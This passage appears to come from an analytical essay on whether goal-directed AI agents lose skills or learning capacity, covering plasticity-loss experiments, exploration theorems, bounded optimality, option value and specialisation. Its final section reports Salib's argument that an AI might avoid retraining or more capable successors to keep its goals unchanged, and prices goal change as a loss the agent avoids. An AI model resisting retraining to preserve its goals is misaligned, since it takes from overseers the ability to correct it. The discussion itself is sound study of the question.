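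Ibias is right that forgetting is common in neural networks and that many remedies only reduce it. But the paper's definition makes the problem look worse than it is, because it counts any changed answer as catastrophic, even when a model corrects an old mistake while learning something new. Ibias also tests an alternative that stores a representation of each input. It scored 95.32% on a breast-cancer dataset both before and after learning a diabetes dataset. That is a good result, but it doesn't show that methods based on weights must do worse.

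Even a correct version of Theorem 3 would barely support the option-loss argument, because the theorem is about fitting a model's weights to data, not about steering the world. It also concerns an agent's repertoire rather than its capacity to learn, and its proof assumes that the model learns something from the second task.

### Networks that gradually stop learning

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence that training can damage the capacity to learn, in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They paired 1,000 classes of photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, to create up to half a million tasks, such as telling cats from houses. For each task, they trained a network on 1,200 images, tested it on 200 others, and moved it on to a new pair. Later pairs were no harder than earlier ones, so a falling score meant the network was learning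 less well. The test covered only the current pair, so forgetting old pairs couldn't lower the score.

The networks got up to 88% right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little or no better than a far simpler linear network. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2023) earlier reported a fall in accuracy from 89% to 77%.

In another experiment, a network learned to recognise five classes of image, then ten, and so on up to 100. The researchers kept training it on the old classes too, so that forgetting wouldn't affect the result. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same classes, presumably because its earlier learning helped. After 40 classes it began to fall behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower.

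In these networks, many units had become dormant or too similar to one another. Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues explain in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) why gradient descent may not repair this. A unit stuck at an extreme value hardly responds to training, and two units that have become identical can receive the same updates and stay identical.

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, *continual backpropagation*, replaces a few of the least useful units as training goes on. It scores each unit by a running average of

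size of the unit's output × total size of its outgoing weights

and gives the lowest-scoring units new random incoming weights. Their outgoing weights start at zero, so a new unit doesn't disturb what the network already knows, and the method protects it from replacement until it has had time to become useful. In the experiment with 100 classes, the final layer had 512 units and lost about one every 200 updates. This was enough to eliminate the loss of plasticity. On the ImageNet tasks, a simpler remedy that penalises large weights also kept networks learning for at least 5,000 tasks, though less well.

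Those networks were small and worked on images. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. They trained the models on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens of each at a time. After every full cycle, they trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly its errors fell, and discarded the copy.

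Learning other languages initially made Vietnamese easier for most of the models, but all of them eventually got worse at learning it. The two smallest models began to decline after the first cycle, and the 83-million-parameter model after the seventh. The effect was fairly small, and larger models held out longer. The researchers fitted the formula

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

where P is the number of parameters and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline begins. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a model with a billion parameters, the formula gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, but that is an extrapolation to three times the size of the largest model they trained.

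Short periods of further training may do much less damage. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) describes fine-tuning a language model with half a billion parameters on three tasks in turn, for 20 passes each. The later tasks became only slightly harder to learn.

### A goal or a training method

These networks were all trained towards an objective, so the objective might have caused their decline. Dohare and colleagues ran an experiment that separates the effect of the objective from that of the training method. They trained a simulated robot ant to walk on a floor that never changed, rewarding it for moving forwards efficiently. Under PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, the ant improved for about 3 million steps and then got worse. After 20 million steps, it was failing every time.

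The researchers then added continual backpropagation and a slight penalty on large weights, and the ant kept improving for all 50 million steps. Both ants had the same reward, body and floor, so the difference came from the training method, and pursuing that goal wasn't enough to cause the collapse.

Loss of plasticity also depends on the type of network. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) presents theory and experiments suggesting that deep *linear* networks don't lose plasticity. But these networks can learn only linear representations, no matter how many layers they have, which limits what they can learn.

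The ImageNet experiment also doesn't fit well with the idea that narrow goals reduce the capacity to learn, because the network lost plasticity after training on 2,000 different tasks. Its constant goal of reducing error can't alone explain the loss, since the networks that kept learning had the same goal.

### When success makes experience less varied

A goal might still reduce an agent's learning capacity indirectly, by changing what the agent experiences. For example, a warehouse robot that keeps learning on the job might clear the aisles and fence them off to deliver parcels faster. It would then meet the same few situations every day and learn only from those. After a year, its network might be so specialised that it would be slow to learn anything else.

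Dohare and colleagues point out that a learning agent's behaviour affects the data it receives, even if the environment doesn't change. But steering the world towards a small target needn't make the agent's experience uniform. For example, a chess program that wins every game still encounters new positions. The robot's experience narrows because it removes the obstacles, whereas a robot that learned to drive around them would keep encountering new ones.

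An agent can also narrow its experience by giving up on exploration. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent with two actions. One always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but the agent initially thinks there is a 50% chance that it will always give 0. A reward counts for 90% as much as the same reward one step earlier.

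At the start, trying the uncertain action once is worth 0.5875 on average, compared with 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent should explore. If it tries the action at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes about 99% sure that the action will never give a reward, and another attempt is worth at most about 0.46. The agent then does better by taking the safe reward forever, so it may never find out that the uncertain action has started giving rewards.

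This agent's experience has become as narrow as possible, but it can still learn. If we forced it to take the other action once and it received a reward of 1, it would immediately revise its beliefs and switch to that action. A neural network might not recover as easily, because long training on the same data can change how it responds to new data.

*SingularClip* (2026) offers a mechanism for this. Over long training, a network's weights tend to concentrate on a few directions (particular combinations of inputs). This usually does little harm while the task stays the same, but if a new task depends on other directions, the network receives a weaker learning signal and adapts more slowly. If this is right, the warehouse robot could lose learning capacity for years with no visible effect on its deliveries.

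A network can deteriorate without any change in its task, as the ant's did on the unchanging floor. But Dohare and colleagues saw similar results when they changed the floor's friction every 2 million steps, so the steady floor doesn't seem to have been the main problem.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues come closer to testing narrower data, because they trained some of their models both on one language at a time and on a constant mixture of all eight. With the mixture, the 27-million-parameter model took 475 billion tokens to become worse at learning Vietnamese than it had been at its first test. With one language at a time, it took only 320 billion. Varied data might therefore protect the capacity to learn, but the two figures have different starting points, since the first test came after 5 billion tokens in one case and 40 billion in the other. Both models also saw the same eight languages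 overall, and the sudden switches between languages could explain the difference.

Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, give a reason to suspect that abrupt switches between tasks contribute to the loss of plasticity. In one experiment, a network had to memorise random labels for images of handwritten digits, and the labels changed with each task. When the labels changed all at once, the network's accuracy fell from 100% to the level of guessing within 50 tasks. When Liu and Mou blended each set of labels into the next in steps of 2%, accuracy stayed nearly perfect. Finer steps preserved more plasticity, both in this experiment and in one with a small language model.

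If abrupt change causes most of the loss in the capacity to learn, an agent that kept its surroundings steady might protect that capacity. It could still have trouble if its control failed and everything changed at once, although in these experiments serious losses appeared only after a dozen or more sudden changes.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of control. A researcher could do so by giving two copies of an agent the same goal, training method and number of updates, letting only one remove the obstacles in its world, and then teaching both an unfamiliar task. If the agent that removed the obstacles learned more slowly, that would support the idea that pursuing a goal can indirectly reduce the capacity to learn. Repeating the test with continual backpropagation would show whether a better training method removes the effect.

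### How learning everything can cost an agent its options

Greater learning capacity can also come with lower environment option value. Cohen and colleagues' main theorem says, roughly, that an agent certain to eventually learn the best behaviour in any computable environment will end up either destroyed or incapacitated. An environment is computable if a program could calculate the probability of each observation and reward.

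Rewards in their model run from 0 to 1, and the *value* of a policy is the average future reward it can expect, with later rewards counting for less. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment, the gap between its value and the best possible value shrinks to zero with probability 1. The theorem also requires Cohen and colleagues' No Heaven assumption, that nothing the agent can do in its actual environment will keep its reward close to the maximum for ever.

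Under these conditions, the agent has to keep trying everything. Suppose it has pressed a red button 50 times without result and decides never to press it again. There is a computable environment that has behaved exactly like the real one so far but gives the maximum reward forever after the 51st press. In that environment, the agent would always fall short of the best it could do, because the No Heaven assumption means it can't already be doing so well that pressing the button wouldn't help. This would break the guarantee, so the agent has to press the button again. The same reasoning applies to the 52nd press.

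Some of the things the agent tries will be dangerous. If a sequence of actions has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. It will eventually be destroyed unless it permanently loses access to every opportunity for destruction. Cohen and colleagues call an agent that has lost this access *incapacitated*. They compare this with a psychiatric hospital, where even a pen gives someone the capacity to harm themselves.

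"Incapacitated" may be too strong a word for some of these cases. An agent that made itself indestructible would also fit the definition, and it might have many options left. Cohen and colleagues accept that the word doesn't suit a chess program that can't destroy itself, but they argue that for an advanced agent in the real world, losing every means of self-destruction would involve a huge loss of capacity.

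The guarantee does not protect an agent from losing options, because it compares the agent only with the best it could do from its present position. An agent that falls into a well while exploring still satisfies the guarantee if it does the best anyone could from the bottom, even though its environment option value may have collapsed. Exploration causes this loss, which is nearly the reverse of the option-loss argument, where the cause is a narrow goal.

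The agent that settled for a reward of 1/2 avoids this danger by giving up the guarantee. AIXI does too, since it isn't asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring when it judges that the risk is no longer worth it. Both can still learn from what they observe. The theorem implies that no agent can safely insist on finding the best behaviour in every computable environment, but not that every good learner will run into this danger.

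Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious agent called Mentee, which explores by letting a mentor choose its actions, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. They prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that the chance that it hands over control falls towards zero. Mentee could learn to fly a plane from a good pilot without first crashing one, but it might never discover a manoeuvre that the pilot wouldn't try.

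## Whether a goal-directed agent would keep abilities it rarely uses

Training can remove an agent's skills without the agent choosing to lose them. An agent might also drop skills deliberately, like the agent that deleted its spare routes in the four-outcome world. It might do so because skills take up memory, some need practice, and the more of them it has, the longer it may take to find the right one. Every real agent has limited memory and time, unlike AIXI, which has unlimited computing power.

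### The best program for a limited machine

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, propose a standard for judging agents with limited resources. A perfectly rational agent would take the best available action at every instant, but choosing takes time, so no such agent exists outside trivial environments. An agent that finds the best action eventually may be no more useful. They give the example of a chess program that picks the right move but takes 10⁵⁰ times too long. They therefore compare whole programs that could run on the same machine. An agent is *bounded optimal* if it runs

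the program l, among all those in L_M, that maximises V(l, M, E)

Here M is the machine, L_M is the set of programs it can run, E is the environment, and V is how well the machine does in E when it runs program l.

Suppose a robot that makes paperclips has 8 gigabytes of memory. Shaping wire takes up 5, clearing jams takes 3 and putting out fires takes 3, so it can't hold all three skills. If jams are common and fires are rare, the best program leaves out firefighting. In a fireworks factory, the best program might leave out clearing jams instead, although the robot's goal and memory are the same.

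A shortage of memory can favour general skills over narrow ones. To multiply any two numbers from 0 to 999, the robot could memorise a million products. Or it could memorise the hundred products of single digits and learn long multiplication, which takes far less memory and also works for larger numbers. But long multiplication is slower, so a robot with plenty of memory and very little time might do better with the narrower method of memorising every product.

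*Orthogonality is expensive* emphasises how much time planning takes. An agent that plans using a model of the world has to search through possible plans whenever it acts. Many machine-learning systems instead train a network to go straight from a situation to an action. This moves most of the computation into training, and the network needn't learn about anything that doesn't affect its reward. But a policy that works very well for one reward function may work very badly for another. So an agent with one goal and little time to think may well end up narrow, while an agent with the same goal and more time could plan instead.

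### When a skill is worth its upkeep

We can use a simple rule to decide whether an agent should keep a particular skill. Suppose the skill costs c per month to keep, the agent needs it in any given month with probability p, and having it in such a month is worth V. If the agent drops the skill and then needs it, it can either relearn it at a cost of r or go without and lose V. It will choose whichever is cheaper, so it should keep the skill if

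p × (the smaller of V and r) > c

Suppose a paperclip-making agent knows how to pump out a flooded mine. Keeping the skill uses up 1 paperclip a month. There is a 1% chance of a flood each month, and pumping out the mine is worth 500 paperclips. If the agent could never relearn the skill, dropping it would lose an average of 0.01 × 500 = 5 paperclips a month. That is more than the 1 paperclip saved, so the agent should keep the skill. If it could relearn the skill using 50 paperclips, dropping it would lose an average of only 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 paperclips a month, so the agent should drop it.

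The burden of relearning an ability, r, has to include any harm that happens before the agent has relearned it. A lifeguard who had forgotten how to swim couldn't relearn in time to save someone who was drowning, so for her r is effectively infinite.

The rule applies to agents with one goal or many, but the number of goals can affect p. Suppose an agent has ten goals, and each gives it a separate 0.1% chance of needing the pump in a given month, so p is about 1%. With only one of those goals, p would be 0.1%, and the agent should drop the skill even if it could never relearn it, since 0.001 × 500 is only 0.5. A narrow goal can therefore lead to a smaller repertoire. But a single difficult goal can also require frequent use of many skills, as Ashby's law suggests for a paperclip maker that faces varied opposition.

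If an agent drops skills because it can relearn them, its ability to learn becomes more valuable, and it has more reason to protect that ability. Suppose the paperclip maker has twenty skills like pumping and needs each one independently of the others. If it couldn't learn, it should keep all twenty, at a cost of 20 a month. If it can relearn each one for 50, it should drop them all and spend an average of 10 a month on relearning. Its ability to learn then saves it 10 a month, and is worth more if it may also need skills it has never had.

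The result changes if emergencies happen together. Suppose the agent needs all twenty skills in the same month, again with a probability of 1%, and has time to relearn only one. Its average monthly loss would be 0.01 × (50 + 19 × 500) = 95.5 if it dropped all of them, compared with 20 if it kept them. An agent that applied the rule to each skill separately would wrongly drop them all.

A software agent may also be able to store a skill as a file. If storing the skill took 0.01 units of resources a month and reloading it took 2, the agent would use an average of 0.03 units a month, much less than it would use by keeping the skill ready or relearning it. A stored skill counts as part of the agent's repertoire only if we let the agent load the file during the test.

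### When control makes a skill unnecessary

An agent can make itself less likely to need a skill by making its surroundings more predictable. Suppose the warehouse robot from the previous section knows how to restack a fallen pallet. Keeping the skill takes away 1 unit of value a month, and using it when a pallet falls adds 500. If the robot lost the skill, it could not relearn it. The robot then fences off the aisles, and pallets fall less often.

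| | Chance of needing the skill each month | Average monthly loss from dropping it | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fences | 1% | 5 | Keep |
| After the fences | 0.1% | 0.5 | Drop |

In this case, steering the world into fewer states gives the robot a reason to drop some of its skills. This is a version of the premise missing from the option-loss argument, that closing off futures also makes an agent lose skills. But it holds only if keeping a skill uses enough resources to make dropping it worthwhile, and if the robot can drop it without damaging the skills it wants to keep. The second condition may be difficult for a neural network to meet, because it can use the same weights for many skills.

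The robot must also prevent the problem instead of dealing with it each time. In the example of Ashby's law, the dial always ends at 0, but something still knocks it to any of eight positions. The agent therefore needs all eight of its responses as often as ever. If it bolted the dial in place, it could forget the responses. A world with few outcomes can still require many skills if it has many disturbances.

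Preventing problems also creates new work. The robot may now need to mend fences, and if a fence fails, it may suddenly need to restack pallets again. If it estimated p only from the quiet months since it built the fences, it would probably underestimate p and drop skills it should have kept.

### Choices that can't be undone

The rule assumes that the agent knows p. If it doesn't, and it can't relearn the skill, it may do better to wait before dropping it. Economists have studied this kind of problem since 1974, when Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry wrote about irreversible decisions.

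Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the basic model. A planner must decide whether to develop a piece of land now or preserve it for the moment. Development is permanent, but the planner will learn in the next period how much the land is worth in each condition. The value of being able to wait is

option value = E[max(K, D)] − max(E[K], E[D])

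K is the next-period benefit if the land is still preserved, D is the benefit if it is developed, and E is an average over what the planner might learn. The first term is the benefit the planner can expect from waiting and then making the better choice. The second is the benefit the planner can expect from choosing now based on averages.

The same formula applies to skills. Suppose an agent could permanently erase its French to free some memory. Next year, French is equally likely to be worth 10, if the agent gets French customers, or 0, if it doesn't. The free memory will be worth 6 either way. If the agent had to choose now, erasing French would be better, because French is worth only 5 on average. But if it waits to find out, it can keep French when that is worth 10 and erase it otherwise, for an average of 8. The option value is 8 − 6 = 2, so the agent should keep its French for now if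 it loses less than 2 this year by doing so.

Fisher admits that he, like generations of cost-benefit analysts, has made decisions by replacing uncertain benefits with their averages. In this example, an agent that did the same would erase its French immediately.

The option value is never negative, and it doesn't depend on the agent disliking risk. But as the OECD explains, it arises only when there is uncertainty, the choice is irreversible and the agent could learn more later. An agent that could easily relearn French would lose little by erasing it today. Waiting also wouldn't help if the agent learned nothing more about its customers in the meantime. The basic model treats the decision as all or nothing, so its conclusion may not hold when an agent can choose how much to give up.

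Economists' option value differs from environment option value, which averages over a range of possible goals. A chess player who is certain she wants only to win loses a lot of environment option value when she checkmates her opponent, but she loses no option value in Fisher's sense, because nothing she could learn by waiting would change her mind.

Option value gives the warehouse robot a reason to wait before dropping a skill once the fences go up. It could keep the skill through one winter to see whether the fences hold. If they do, the robot may still drop the skill later.

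### What the sea squirt gives up

In *Consciousness Explained*, Dennett (1991) tells the story of the sea squirt, an animal that gives up an ability it no longer needs. A young sea squirt swims until it finds a rock to live on, attaches itself for life and then eats its brain.

The adult does have a brain, however. NeuroDojo's *Eating your own brain* (2010) quotes the zoologists Mackie and Burighel, who describe the adult's brain as about ten times the size of the larva's and just as well adapted to its way of life.

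The larva of *Ciona*, the most studied group of sea squirts, is about a millimetre long. *Parallel visual circuitry in a basal chordate* gives it about 170 neurons in its central nervous system, while Capitanio, Mercurio and colleagues (2026) give fewer than 100 in *Proteome analysis refines molecular processes underlying metamorphosis in the ascidian Ciona intestinalis*. With these few neurons it can swim upwards and respond to light and touch.

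When the larva settles, it absorbs its tail and loses most of its neurons. Non-neuronal cells lining its neural tube then produce most of the adult's neurons, but some larval neurons survive. In *Specification and survival of post-metamorphic branchiomeric neurons in a non-vertebrate chordate*, Gigante, Piekarz and colleagues (2024) gave larvae a protein that changes from green to red under ultraviolet light. They turned the protein red in neurons from the larva's "neck" and later found red cells in the young adult's brain. They think these cells include neurons that control the flow of water through the gills.

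The adult sea squirt also loses the larva's light-sensing cells, but *Transcription Factors of the bHLH Family Delineate Vertebrate Landmarks* reports that it can still respond to changes in light by contracting its siphons or releasing eggs and sperm. In *The nervous system of the adult ascidian Ciona intestinalis Type A*, Osugi, Sasakura and Satake (2017) traced its nerves to all eight lobes of one siphon and all six of the other.

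The sea squirt therefore fits part of the keep-or-discard rule. Once it has attached itself to a rock, it almost certainly won't need to swim again, and it loses the equipment for swimming. But it also gains abilities the larva lacks, such as feeding, so its repertoire doesn't obviously shrink. The animal also inherits this whole sequence rather than deciding what to keep, so natural selection made any trade-off between swimming and other abilities. The size of its brain is also weak evidence of how readily it learns.

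### Whether the no-free-lunch theorem favours specialists

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that AI developers should stop aiming for generality. They think a system that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry is unlikely to beat specialists at either task.

One argument by Goldfeder and colleagues uses the no-free-lunch theorem from the discussion of goal-complete AI. Under this theorem, any two methods perform equally well on average over all possible problems when each problem has equal weight. The researchers infer that nobody could build an AI that is good at everything computable.

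Suppose a light is either on or off at each of three moments, and two predictors have to guess its third state after seeing the first two. The first predictor always guesses that the light will stay as it is. The second guesses that the light will change if it has just changed, and stay as it is if it hasn't. Four of the eight possible sequences are regular, meaning that the light either stays the same throughout or changes every time.

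| Predictor | Correct over all eight sequences | Correct over the four regular sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Expects the light to stay as it is | 4 | 2 |
| Expects the last step to repeat | 4 | 4 |

Over all eight sequences, the two predictors tie, as the theorem implies. If only regular sequences occur, the more adaptable predictor is always right, while the other is right half the time. AISafety.info similarly argues that an AGI needs to do well only in our universe, whose laws give it a lot of structure to exploit. Doing badly in universes without that structure wouldn't matter to it.

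The theorem doesn't favour specialists either. Averaged over every possible problem, a system designed for protein folding does no better than one that guesses. A specialist has an advantage only when we restrict the problems, and then a generalist may have one too. If the light never changed, both predictors would always be right, but the first would need only one state of the light as input instead of two. It would therefore take less computation to run, which is an advantage when resources are limited.

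Goldfeder and colleagues also make a stronger argument, about resources. If an agent divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the amount for each task approaches zero, so an agent that concentrates on a few tasks should do better at those. This rules out excelling at everything. But a real agent has a finite number of tasks, and effort spent on one can help with another, as when someone who speaks Spanish starts learning Italian. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure, but point out that it can hurt when they compete for space in the same network. How much an agent should specialise therefore depends on its tasks.

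They count it as specialisation when a large model sends each question to a different part of itself. The parts may be specialised, but the whole model still has a broad range of abilities. Their main example of a successful specialist is AlphaFold, which its developers designed and trained specifically to predict protein structures. Its success shows how well a specialist can do, but doesn't show that a system with additional skills couldn't match it.

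Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that humans are far less general than they think. Even Magnus Carlsen, often called the greatest chess player ever, is much weaker than the best chess programs. This shows a limit on how well humans can play chess, but it doesn't show that they can learn only a narrow range of things. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that brains can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that with realistic limits, people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. That is true, but that fraction could still include most of the problems an agent in our world is likely to meet.

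The system they want to build could learn to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and at useful tasks humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it acquired new skills. It resembles the paperclip maker that drops rarely used skills because it can easily relearn them. Their case for specialisation is therefore mostly about which skills a system has at a given time. The case also rests on limited resources, which constrain an agent whether it has one goal or a hundred.

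### Why an AI might decline to improve itself

An agent that relies on relearning must be willing to learn. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) argues that a capable AI might have good reasons not to want to improve itself, although people often assume it would want to because greater ability helps with almost any goal.

Salib imagines an AI that developers rewarded for making paperclips, but which learned to value bending metal into paperclips. This AI could train a more capable successor using the same reward. The successor might discover that casting paperclips is faster than bending them, and come to value casting. The successor would make more paperclips, but it would use up metal that the first AI wanted to bend. The first AI would face a similar risk if it retrained itself, because the training might change its goals.

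Making exact copies would avoid retraining, but if the AI wanted to bend as much metal as possible *itself*, each copy would be a competitor. Salib considers faster hardware a relatively safe improvement, though he thinks a large increase in speed could still change an AI's priorities. He expects an AI to recognise these dangers before it knows how to prevent them, so it would put off improving itself until it could be sure of keeping its goals.

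These are reasons to avoid creating more capable successors or acquiring new abilities through retraining, but not to give up existing skills. If Salib is right, an agent might leave some of its learning capacity unused, and its repertoire might stop growing without shrinking. It could still learn in ways that didn't threaten its goals, such as looking up the instructions for a new pump.

The same worry could make an agent keep more of its rarely used skills. Suppose the paperclip maker can relearn pumping only by retraining. Retraining costs 50 and has a 1% chance of changing the agent's goals, which it would count as a loss of 10,000. The expected cost of relearning is then 50 + 0.01 × 10,000 = 150. Dropping the skill would cost an average of 0.01 × 150 = 1.5 a month, so the agent should pay 1 a month to keep it.
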